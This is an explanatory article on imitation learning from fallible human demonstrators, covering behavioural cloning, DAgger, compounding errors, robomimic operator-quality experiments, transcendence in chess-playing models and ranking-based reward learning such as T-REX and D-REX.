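# Learning from Fallible Experts: Human Error and Uncertainty in Imitation Learning

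## What is learning from demonstrations, and how can the demonstrator be wrong?

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a machine a skill from recordings of a person doing it, such as driving a car, playing a game or moving a robot arm. People can often demonstrate a task that they could not program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. One of their early examples is ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University that trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to turn camera images into driving actions. The system went on to drive itself across North America.

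The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the system learns from. Most of the literature calls this person an "expert", which can imply more skill than they have. Osa and colleagues note that the field often assumes demonstrations are optimal, or at least "good". Real demonstrators drop things, get tired and misjudge distances.

### States, actions, policies and reward

Suppose a person uses a joystick to control a distant robot arm, watching through a camera, and has to make it pick up a cup and put it on a shelf. The state at any moment consists of the arm's joint angles, the cup's position, and how firmly the fingers grip. The operator chooses an action, here a small movement command, and the state changes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The operator follows a policy that nobody could write down, and the system that learns from the operator,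 called the imitator, develops its own.

A reward is a number that scores a state or an action. The total for one attempt is the sum of the rewards over the T steps of a task, and J(π) is the average total that policy π earns. This arrangement of states, actions, transitions and rewards is called a Markov decision process. A decent reward for the cup task would have to cover spilling, scratching the shelf, taking too long and much else. Writing such a reward is hard, which is a large part of why people demonstrate the task instead. The imitator usually never sees a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define its goal as keeping the gap J(π\*) − J(π) small, where π\* is the expert's policy. They add that π\* can be any policy and need not be optimal.

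### Copying, inferring and asking

The simplest way to learn from the operator is to copy them. Behavioural cloning treats the recording as a set of labelled examples, each pairing a state with the action the operator took there, and trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action. Training usually minimises the average of −log π(a | s), which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. This loss doesn't measure whether the cups were handled successfully, so a fumble in the recording counts as much as a clean grasp.

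Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that the demonstrator is pursuing, then trains a policy to maximize it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. A system that has inferred a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a new route.

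But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits any demonstration. Methods therefore add a further criterion. One early approach, apprenticeship learning, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features (speed, stop signs) with weights of bounded size, and searches for a policy that accumulates nearly the same feature totals as the expert. If the totals agree to within some small distance, the two policies' values agree to within the same distance, whatever the true weights are. The learned policy is then guaranteed to be about as good as the demonstrator. Related methods look for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes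 suboptimal, and that the features these methods use always miss something the expert cared about.

The system can also request action labels from the operator during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which the imitator first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then takes control. The operator labels each state the imitator reached with the action they would have taken. The imitator retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

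Labelling every state is tedious, so later methods limit how often they ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, one of several methods that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) review in *Physical AI*, asks when the state looks unfamiliar or when the estimated chance of finishing the task drops. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to intervene, and takes over when the policy performs poorly. Some systems keep asking for as long as they run, which makes the person who answers as much a mentor as a demonstrator.

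### Why small errors grow

DAgger exists because cloning has a weakness that ordinary supervised learning lacks. The imitator's actions decide which states it sees next.

Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the operator, on average, in a fraction ε of the states that the operator visits. A task takes T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the imitator departs from the operator at some point is at most Tε. It may then be in a state that no demonstration covered, such as one with the gripper a centimetre to the left of the cup, and nothing in its training ensures that it acts sensibly there. In the worst case, all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, go wrong too. Multiplying the two gives an extra cost of at most T²ε. Ross and colleagues, who take the result from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, write it as J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε, where J now stands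 for total cost. They note that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

If a robot arm receives 200 commands per attempt and its policy's choice differs from the operator's once in a thousand commands, the bound allows up to 40 steps' worth of extra cost. That is a fifth of the attempt, even though the policy looks 99.9% accurate on the recordings.

With DAgger, ε is measured on the states that the imitator itself reaches. If the imitator controls the arm for the first few steps and the operator for the rest, moving the handover one step later raises the expected cost only if the two would have acted differently at that step. The increase is at most u, the most that a single wrong action can add when the operator has control afterwards. Moving the handover from the start to the end takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. If the operator can always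 recover within about five steps, u is around 5 and the arm's bound falls from 40 to about 1, provided the imitator can get ε just as low on its own states, which are messier.

If a wrong move knocks the cup off the bench and breaks it, the operator cannot repair the damage, so u can be as large as T and the bound no longer shows an advantage over cloning. A state or action that puts good outcomes out of reach is called a trap. These theorems also assume that the task restarts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car, and observe that the earlier formal work covers only the agent that gets new cars.

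Experiments show the effect clearly. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a floating video-game track, which the kart could fall off. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were all much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. DAgger, adding about 1,000 labelled frames per round, produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the method from the effect of extra data by giving two versions of a simulated arm exactly 26,373 labels each. The version with labels on its own states succeeded in 87.8% of scenes, against 66.7% for the version that saw only the expert's states. However, the expert was a trained program that had full information about the scene and could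 label any state instantly, whereas a person with a joystick can be slow or get bored.

Later theoretical work found both better and worse growth rates than T². Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss given earlier can achieve error that grows linearly in T without interaction, if the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the expert's policy is among those the learner considers (realizability). But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that error can grow exponentially in T when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm, even if the expert is smooth and the physical system damps disturbances. These cases are specially constructed, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth when they cloned a simulated walking robot. Simchowitz and colleagues also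 found ways to avoid exponential growth, including policies that commit to short sequences of actions and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. A flawless demonstrator may not provide that range, because someone who never strays from the ideal path never shows how to get back to it.

All these bounds measure how far the imitator is from the operator. J(π\*) includes the operator's own failures, so even perfect copying would not remove them.

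### How a demonstrator goes wrong

The most common error is the random slip, where the operator knows the right action but does another. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared three ways of teaching a robot: guiding it by hand, steering it with a joystick and directing it with hand gestures. On one task, replays succeeded 99.2% of the time for joystick demonstrations, 92.7% for gestures and 88.0% for hand guiding. Across the tasks, replays failed mostly because of faulty manipulation and less often because the demonstrator misunderstood the goal. Hand tracking was unstable, and joystick users had to split one movement into separate shifts and rotations and stop to think about which button to press. Random slips scatter around the intended movement, so they tend to cancel out with enough demonstrations.

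Differences in skill do not cancel as easily, and they depend on the situation and the equipment as much as on the person. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that a human operator completed a tight insertion in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle only about 40% of the time at the default control setting. With a setting that magnified hand movements, the operator reached the target sooner but overshot and wobbled. With a finer setting, the success rate rose. The same operator might carry a cup across the room very well, so a single skill rating would be misleading for one of the two tasks. Later work handles this with an expertise level, a number that measures how close a person's behaviour is to the best behaviour in a given situation.

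A systematic bias is an error in the same direction each time. If the operator always squeezes the cup too hard, every demonstration contains the same error, and more data from that operator only makes the imitator more confident in it. Many methods for inferring goals assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which makes repeated serious mistakes unlikely.

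Demonstrators can also act on false beliefs. In *SLIM* (2025), a project on a legged robot with an arm, people teleoperated the robot for comparison with a trained policy. Their most common failure was running out of time, sometimes because a cube they had not fully grasped slipped from the fingers. *SLIM* attributes the weak grasps to stopping a little short of the cube or misjudging its distance through a single camera. An operator who stops two centimetres short because they think the cube is nearer than it is acts sensibly given that belief. A policy cloned from such an operator will also stop short. A system that infers goals but cannot represent the mistaken belief may infer that the operator prefers to leave a gap.

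Rare catastrophic errors are the hardest to see in data. Someone who has moved a thousand cups safely may once swing the robot's arm into the shelf. One event in a thousand barely changes an average, and the recording may well not include it. Researchers also remove failures from the data, usually for good reasons. *Human-Robot Copilot* mentions that failed attempts can be discarded while the first training set is being collected. *SLIM* disregarded the occasions on which human control tripped the robot's over-current protection, and let the operator start again. This filtering probably helps cloning, but it can make a data set look safer than the person who produced it, and the data can't be used to estimate how often that person makes a catastrophic error.

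These categories overlap. The *SLIM* operators sometimes became less accurate through fatigue, even with a break at least every half hour, and an operator who slips more often as the afternoon goes on looks a lot like one whose skill is declining. Asking for help doesn't avoid the problem either. Gao and colleagues point out that adding corrections to the training data helps only when the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

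### Three things called uncertainty

"Uncertainty" does several jobs in this literature, and the cup shows why it is worth keeping them apart.

Sometimes the word means variation in what the expert does. The operator picks up the cup by the handle on some days and by the rim on others, and both are fine. A policy that averages the two may close the gripper on a spot where neither grasp works. The remedy is a policy that can represent several distinct actions and choose one. Gao and colleagues report that one such method, implicit behavioural cloning, succeeded 83.3% of the time on an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, against 6.7% for a policy trained with squared error, which pulls towards the average. Some of that gap may have another cause, since Simchowitz and colleagues found that more expressive policies help even when the expert has a single strategy.

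Demonstrators can also vary their choices on purpose. Cohen and colleagues describe a travel agent who varies her restaurant recommendations because her clients like variety. An imitator that always chose the restaurant she was most likely to recommend would do the job wrong. More data helps the imitator estimate such variation better but doesn't reduce the variation itself.

Recordings mostly hide the expert's own doubt. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses a car at a crossroads to contrast two kinds of training label. An imitator normally receives only the choice, "turn right", whereas a label that kept the probabilities would look more like 80% right and 20% left. A driver who is 80% sure that right is correct, and therefore always turns right, leaves the same record as a driver who is certain. Similarly, the joystick log records the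 command to close the gripper but not that the operator was half guessing at the depth. A more flexible policy does not help here, because the information is missing from the data. Somebody has to collect it, perhaps by asking how sure the operator was or by giving the operator a second camera.

Finally, the learner can be uncertain about what the expert would do. For example, the arm may meet a cup lying on its side, which no demonstration included. The operator might know exactly how to handle it, in which case only the imitator is uncertain, and more demonstrations would resolve the uncertainty. A common way to detect this is to train several policies on the same data and check whether they disagree. When they do, the sensible response is to stop and query the operator, which means asking for the next action. Cohen and colleagues design an imitator that acts only to the extent that its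 plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise queries.

Confusing these causes practical problems. An imitator that treats the operator's variation as its own ignorance will keep asking whether to use the handle or the rim and getting different answers. One that treats its ignorance as variation will pick at random among grasps for the fallen cup when it should stop. The operator's doubt is worse in one respect, because a query does not resolve it. When asked about a cup whose distance the camera does not show, the operator still has to send a command, and the imitator records the guess as correct. If the operator is sure of the distance but wrong, the imitator's policies will come to agree with one another, its measured uncertainty will disappear, and the gripper will stop two centimetres short every time.

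## How much do flawed demonstrations harm the learned policy?

A line of algebra separates the harm from an operator's consistent error from the harm of having too few demonstrations. If an operator always stops two centimetres short of the cup, more recordings from the same person cannot fix the problem, but they probably will if the operator works well and has recorded only ten attempts.

### The demonstrator's shortfall and the copying gap

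As before, J is the average total reward that a policy earns. The imitator's distance from the best possible policy is then:

J(best) − J(imitator) = [J(best) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(imitator)]

The first bracket is the demonstrator's shortfall, and the second is the copying gap. Suppose the best policy would shelve 95% of cups, the operator shelves 80% and the imitator 60%. The imitator is 35 points below the best policy, with 15 points due to the operator's shortfall and 20 to the copying gap. More recordings of this operator can reduce the copying gap but not the operator's shortfall.

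Most theorems about cloning concern the copying gap. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, for a deterministic expert, the gap is at most of the order of |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible states and N the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues obtained the same 1/N rate for much more general policies, including neural networks, and neither bound depends on the expert's skill.

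Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put both parts into one bound. They scale the rewards so that no attempt earns more than 1, and show that a cloned policy falls short of the best policy by at most about

(C − 1)T/2 + |S|T/N

if we ignore constants and logarithms. N counts recorded steps here. To find C, take each action in each state, divide how often the best policy gets there by how often the recordings do, and keep the largest ratio. When the demonstrator is optimal, C is 1 and the (C − 1)T/2 part vanishes. Otherwise it stays, however large N becomes. This is a worst case and a harsh one: with T = 100 and C = 1.01, that part is already 0.5, half of everything there is to earn. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) also allows for an imperfect expert, by assuming one within a fixed distance of optimal.

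The demonstrator's shortfall and the copying gap are not necessarily independent, since a clumsy operator may also be harder to copy. When several people contribute recordings, "the demonstrator" is a mixture of them. Adding a novice's recordings to an expert's makes the mixture worse, which increases the shortfall. It also supplies more data, which should reduce the copying gap, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

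### Six operators and a square nut

Later work often refers to a measurement by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Their benchmark, robomimic, includes recordings by six people who used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms while watching a video stream, some from thousands of miles away. Two were experienced (the "better" group), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each person recorded 50 demonstrations of a task, so each group supplied 100.

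In the Square task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The better operators took about 9 seconds on average, the okay operators 13 and the worse operators 18. Every recording ends with the nut on the rod, so the groups differ in how they placed it there.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on each group's recordings and on combinations of them. Plain cloning uses only the current state. The recurrent network is also a form of cloning, but it has a memory of up to ten steps, or half a second. BCQ is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards as well as actions. The table gives success rates on Square. Each figure is an average over three training runs, using each run's highest success rate during training, which inflates all the figures somewhat.

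| Training data | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Recurrent network | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% |
| Better + okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% | 22.0% |
| Better + worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% |
| Okay + worse | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
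| One proficient operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

With the number of demonstrations held at 100, replacing the better operators with the worse ones lowered the success rate of plain cloning by almost 37 points and that of the recurrent network by about 27. On an easier task, moving a drink can between bins, plain cloning fell from 83.3% to 56.7%, while the recurrent network fell only from 99.3% to 92.0%. So the harm depends heavily on the task and the learner, even when the operators are the same.

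More surprisingly, adding the worse operators' recordings to the better operators' lowered plain cloning's score from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised the recurrent network's from 66.0% to 73.3%. Demonstration quality still mattered for the recurrent network, which did better with 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator than with 300 from all six, even under a shorter time limit.

The recurrent network may have improved because its memory let it recognise an operator's style. Extra data can't be the whole explanation, because plain cloning got worse with the same data. An experienced and an inexperienced operator can send very different commands from the same state, such as when the gripper is just above the nut. Plain cloning, which Mandlekar and colleagues describe as minimising squared error, tends towards a compromise between those commands. The recurrent network has half a second of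 history showing whether the arm has been moving quickly or slowly, and can continue in the same way. It could also represent several possible actions at once, and when Mandlekar and colleagues removed that ability, success on the six-operator data fell sharply.

Wider coverage is another possible explanation. Inexperienced operators get into awkward positions that the experts avoid, and their recordings show at least one way out of each. The 2021 experiments did not distinguish between these explanations, which may all be partly right.

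### Why rewards did not rescue the 2021 learners

Offline reinforcement learning seems well suited to mixed data because, unlike cloning, it can use rewards to estimate which actions led to success and prefer those. Kumar and colleagues analysed one such method and found a bound that shrinks to zero as data accumulates, even when C is above 1. In principle, then, more data can overcome the demonstrator's shortfall, provided the recordings contain the good actions often enough.

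In the robomimic results, by contrast, BCQ, which chooses the highest-valued action among those that look typical of the data, did worse than plain cloning on every set in the table. A second method, CQL, which deliberately keeps its value estimates low, had a best success rate of 5.3% on Square, reached with the proficient operator's recordings. The implementations could work, since BCQ succeeded 91.3% of the time, against 65.3% for plain cloning, on recordings made by partly trained software agents lifting a cube.

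Mandlekar and colleagues then had one experienced operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions. In one attempt the operator put the can in the right bin, and in the other threw it out of the robot's reach. A learner that can tell these apart should be close to perfect, but BCQ scored 44.7% and CQL 6.0%, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning and 70.0% for the recurrent network. IRIS, which combines value estimates with some use of history, scored highest at 75.3%, and Mandlekar and colleagues suggested that this combination was worth pursuing.

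These results are for 2021 methods, and later evidence is more favourable to offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues found that it could outperform cloning after careful tuning, especially when the only reward comes at the end of a long task or the data is noisy. *AWLS* (2026) tested policies for a simulated robot hand on mixtures of clean and noisy demonstrations, where the noise had cut the demonstrator's success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. Every method got worse as the noisy share grew, but one that used value estimates to favour better actions still outperformed cloning. However, a program had added that noise to a trained agent's movements. Offline reinforcement learning already did well on machine-made data in 2021, and a hesitant person demonstrating with a phone makes different kinds of errors.

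### Slow successes

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) reused the better and worse operators' recordings to estimate how many demonstrations from one group it takes to match one from the other. They trained recurrent policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with up to 24 training runs for each kind of set, and compared the set sizes that gave equal success rates.

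On Square, with robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds, a policy needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse operators as from the better ones. With 100 seconds allowed, the ratio fell to 1.11. Policies trained on 100 worse demonstrations succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100, while policies trained on 100 better ones improved only from 55% to 57%. Most of the apparent harm on Square therefore came from policies completing the task after the 25-second limit. The ratio fell in the same way for a diffusion policy, a newer design that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. On the can task, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the harm there had a cause other than slowness.

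These figures can be used to split the loss roughly into shortfall and copying gap. Thirteen of the worse operators' 100 Square recordings ran past 25 seconds, and none of the better operators' did. If only success within 25 seconds counts, the shortfall is about 13 points for the worse operators and zero for the better ones, and the copying gaps are about 52 and 45 points. The recordings contain only successes, so these shortfalls understate how often the operators failed. The copying gap was by far the larger loss for both groups, which helps to explain why more data of poor quality could still be worth having.

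Whether a slow success counts as a flaw depends on the job, but the policies did learn slowness from the demonstrations. In attempts with a single grasp, policies trained on the worse operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as those trained on the better operators. Even with the 100-second limit, the policies trained on the worse operators achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

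### Is it worth adding a weaker operator's recordings?

Guo and colleagues found that adding worse demonstrations is usually worthwhile if the recordings already exist. They took sets of better demonstrations in four different sizes and added an equal number of worse ones to each. Success rose for every set at all three time limits they tested. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones raised success as much as adding another 18 better ones.

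The less experienced operators' demonstrations took nearly twice as long to make, which adds to the cost of new recordings. At the 25-second limit, adding their demonstrations to an existing set was cheaper than adding those of experienced operators only if the less experienced operators earned less than about a quarter as much per hour.

Mixing demonstrations from different people also does harm of its own. A half-and-half set needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predicted. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on the worse operators alone. The slow operators' longer recordings supply more training examples, which might have skewed the mixture towards them, but the harm from mixing remained when Guo and colleagues gave each recording equal weight. A conflict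 between fast and slow styles would fit these results. Differences in skill are probably not the only cause, since combining the two experienced operators also hurt. At 40 demonstrations, a policy trained on just one of them had odds of success about 1.8 times as high as a policy trained on both. The recurrent network's half-second of memory is evidently not enough to handle every difference between people.

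The relative importance of data quality and quantity also depends on the task. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion policies on robomimic's mixed data and chose which demonstrations to drop by estimating each one's influence on success. On the Square task, dropping almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On the cube-lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough. On a two-armed task in which one arm hands a hammer to the other, some demonstrations harmed the policy, and a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 recordings beat a published diffusion policy. Agia and colleagues suggest that removal helps most in complex tasks that need precision, but Square also needs precision, so the hypothesis doesn't fit all of their results.

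An operator's label also does not determine how useful the recordings will be. In Agia and colleagues' experiments, the data sets with the highest-rated operators did not produce the best policies. Guo and colleagues compared all six robomimic operators individually, with only three training runs per person, and found that one "worse" operator's demonstrations were slightly more useful than one "okay" operator's. The other "worse" operator's demonstrations were much less useful than either.

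Poor demonstrations can harm even large models with broad prior training. Agia and colleagues found that π0, a general-purpose robot model, did better after they removed such demonstrations from its final training data.

### Failed attempts

Failed demonstrations are worse to imitate than slow successful ones, which still show the robot how to finish the task. A policy that perfectly copied the operator in the two-attempt can test would throw the can away half the time.

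In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) used that data set to compare ways of filtering out failures. After their own filter was applied, 99.4% of the remaining recorded steps came from successful attempts, and a transformer policy succeeded 99.2% of the time. With the best competing filter, only 57% of the remaining steps came from successes, and the success rate was 76.0%. Failed examples still harmed the policy despite its newer architecture, and removing them eliminated that harm.

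Lee and colleagues saw similar harm on a real robot with GR00T N1, another large pretrained model. They recorded 100 successes and 50 failures at opening a cabinet placed in five different positions. The model trained on all 150 recordings opened the cabinet in 5 of 20 attempts, well below the demonstrators' success rate of two in three.

Discarding every failure may still waste useful data. *X-Diffusion* (2025) used demonstrations by human hands, including some movements that a robot could not physically reproduce. Training on all the demonstrations did worse than training on the feasible ones alone. But the best policy on every task also used the infeasible ones, only in the noisier stages of training, where noise hides the fine detail of a movement but not its rough shape. These demonstrations were flawed because human and robot bodies differ, and an operator's failed grasp may contain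 less useful information.

### Mistakes followed by recovery

When an operator drops the nut, picks it up and places it on the rod, the recording contains a mistake but also a recovery. The kart-driving policy cloned in Ross and colleagues' experiment was trained on too few recoveries. A weak operator's recordings could therefore be valuable partly because of their errors.

In the robomimic recordings, Guo and colleagues counted a second grasp in 19 of the worse operators' 100 Square demonstrations and in 2 of the better operators'. The policies reproduced this difference: with 100 demonstrations, those trained on the worse operators grasped more than once in 27% of attempts, compared with 9% for those trained on the better operators. About half of the successes that took the first group of policies more than 25 seconds included a second grasp or a lost grip, so some of these late successes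 were recoveries from mistakes.

This is suggestive, but cloning copies the mistake along with the recovery. A policy that learns to pick up a dropped nut may also learn to drop it, and a cleaner first grasp would have made some of those second grasps unnecessary. Guo and colleagues only counted the events. Finding out which effect is larger would require training on the recoveries with the preceding mistakes cut out.

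## When can a learner perform better than the people it imitates?

An imitator that kept an operator's skill but made fewer slips would outperform the operator. The copying gap from earlier, J(demonstrator) − J(imitator), would then be negative. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that an exact copy of several experts cannot outperform the best of them, but that a small change in how the copy chooses its actions sometimes makes this possible.

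### An average of experts and a vote among them

Suppose several experts contribute equally to a data set and all face the same situations. With unlimited data, an imitator trained on the usual logarithmic loss learns the average of their move probabilities. If there are two experts, and one plays a move 90% of the time and the other 50%, the imitator plays it 70% of the time. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' and can't exceed the best expert's.

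At a temperature setting of 1, the imitator draws actions with the probabilities it learned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it chooses the most probable action more and more often, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when the imitator earns more reward than the best expert. They proved that this occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the most probable action earns more, on average, than the best expert does.

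Suppose a single chess player faces a position with ten legal moves, one of them best. The player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random, so the best move has a probability of 64% and every other move 4%. An imitator that copies these probabilities exactly plays the best move 64% of the time, but one that always chooses the most probable move plays it every time. Even if the player moved at random 90% of the time, the best move would have a probability of 19% and every other move 9%, and the second imitator would still always play the best move if it had enough games to detect the difference.

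Now suppose five players face a position where capturing a pawn loses the game. Three always capture it, and two always find the right reply. An exact copy of the group plays the right reply 40% of the time. The low-temperature imitator captures the pawn every time, which is worse than the exact copy and far worse than the two players who avoid the mistake. The same problem arises with the single operator who always stops two centimetres short of the cup, because the most common action is again the wrong one. Correcting either error takes outside information, such as a model of that particular bias.

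For the vote to work, the right action must get more probability than any single wrong one in enough of the situations that matter, but errors don't have to be perfectly independent. Shared errors are more harmful than random ones because they concentrate on one wrong action instead of spreading over many. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the vote works for specialists who are each perfect in their own area and random elsewhere, because in each situation only the specialist's choices concentrate on one action.

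Low temperature also removes variety that the expert intended, such as the travel agent's. The theory scores each choice separately, so variety does not raise the score.

### Chess models that outplayed their data

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models (50 million parameters) on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given the moves and the result as text, but were not given the board or the rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The researchers calculated each model rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

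At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. This advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them at any temperature.

The gains came mostly from a few positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that weak players move sensibly for a while and then blunder, each in their own way, so the vote removes the blunders.

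Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player with added noise, but the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. To check this, they measured how widely players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety as the rating limit rose. If stronger players mostly make the same mistakes, a vote among them would correct few of those mistakes.

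The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin. It comes from three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position occurs only once. Varied moves may also be equally good, so variety isn't the same as independent error. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may have trouble getting much above a rating of 1500, whatever its training data. Zhang and colleagues did find the same pattern in a simulated classification task with five noisy experts, where the learner beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low. They don't claim that the chess models found ideas that a human expert couldn't.

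### When experts know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to combine people's skills. Skill denoising is the vote just described. Skill selection means answering each question as the people who know about it would. Skill generalisation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them could give.

Abreu and colleagues tested each one using a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on them. Each simulated expert held a mix of true and false beliefs and wrote short paragraphs about them. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs.

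In the denoising experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right, with errors drawn independently. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The independent errors make this a very favourable case, since real people often get a fact wrong in the same way.

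Skill selection can survive shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose two lawyers know the answer to a legal question and eight other people share the same wrong belief. If everyone writes equally often, the wrong answer wins by eight to two. If each lawyer writes about it ten times as often as each of the others, the right answer wins by twenty to eight. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that beating both requires

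E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is the reward an expert earns on a question, g is the probability that an example of that question came from that expert, and the average runs over the test questions. The better expert on a question must also tend to be its more frequent source. Under this condition even an exact copy can beat everyone, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. In the experiments, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, although each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

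Less skilled people often don't abstain from giving demonstrations. In robomimic, the least skilled operators supplied as many demonstrations as the most skilled. The system then has to estimate who is good at what. ILEED tries to do this by estimating each demonstrator's skill in each situation.

Skill generalisation was much harder. The test questions required two facts, such as a person's employer and then the employer's home city, with each fact known to a different expert. A model trained on 80,000 examples of two-step facts within single areas of expertise correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed between areas. Guessing based on which answers were common scored 20%. Rewording the one-step facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%, but this turns the problem back into skill selection, since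 some expert knows each step.

### Learning from which attempts were better

A vote can only select actions that some expert took reasonably often. If every operator spills some of the coffee, the most probable movement will likely spill some too. Ranking the attempts can avoid this problem. If an observer sorts twelve attempts from worst to best, and the better ones spill less, a reward function that reproduces the order has to penalise spilling. Training a policy on that reward may then produce a movement that spills nothing.

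Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R_i is the sum of these rewards over attempt i. The network trains to make the ranking probable, taking the chance that attempt j ranks above attempt i to be

exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

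Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn as much of the learned reward as possible. Standard inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so the demonstrator's failures tend to become part of the goal. T-REX only needs a reward that scores better attempts above worse ones.

T-REX learned each of eight Atari games from twelve ranked demonstrations by partly trained programs, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong it improved slightly on the demonstrations, even though the learned reward was higher for long, inconclusive games. These results are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. When the demonstrations came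 from novice human players, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games.

The ranking is new information, and in these experiments it came from the true game score. Real rankings contain mistakes, but in a simulated walking task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairwise comparisons. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari attempts. The workers' combined judgements were right 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

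#### Rankings made with noise

Ranking demonstrations takes extra work, and many existing data sets have no rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proposed D-REX, which generates rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks attempts with less noise above attempts with more. D-REX then uses T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking.

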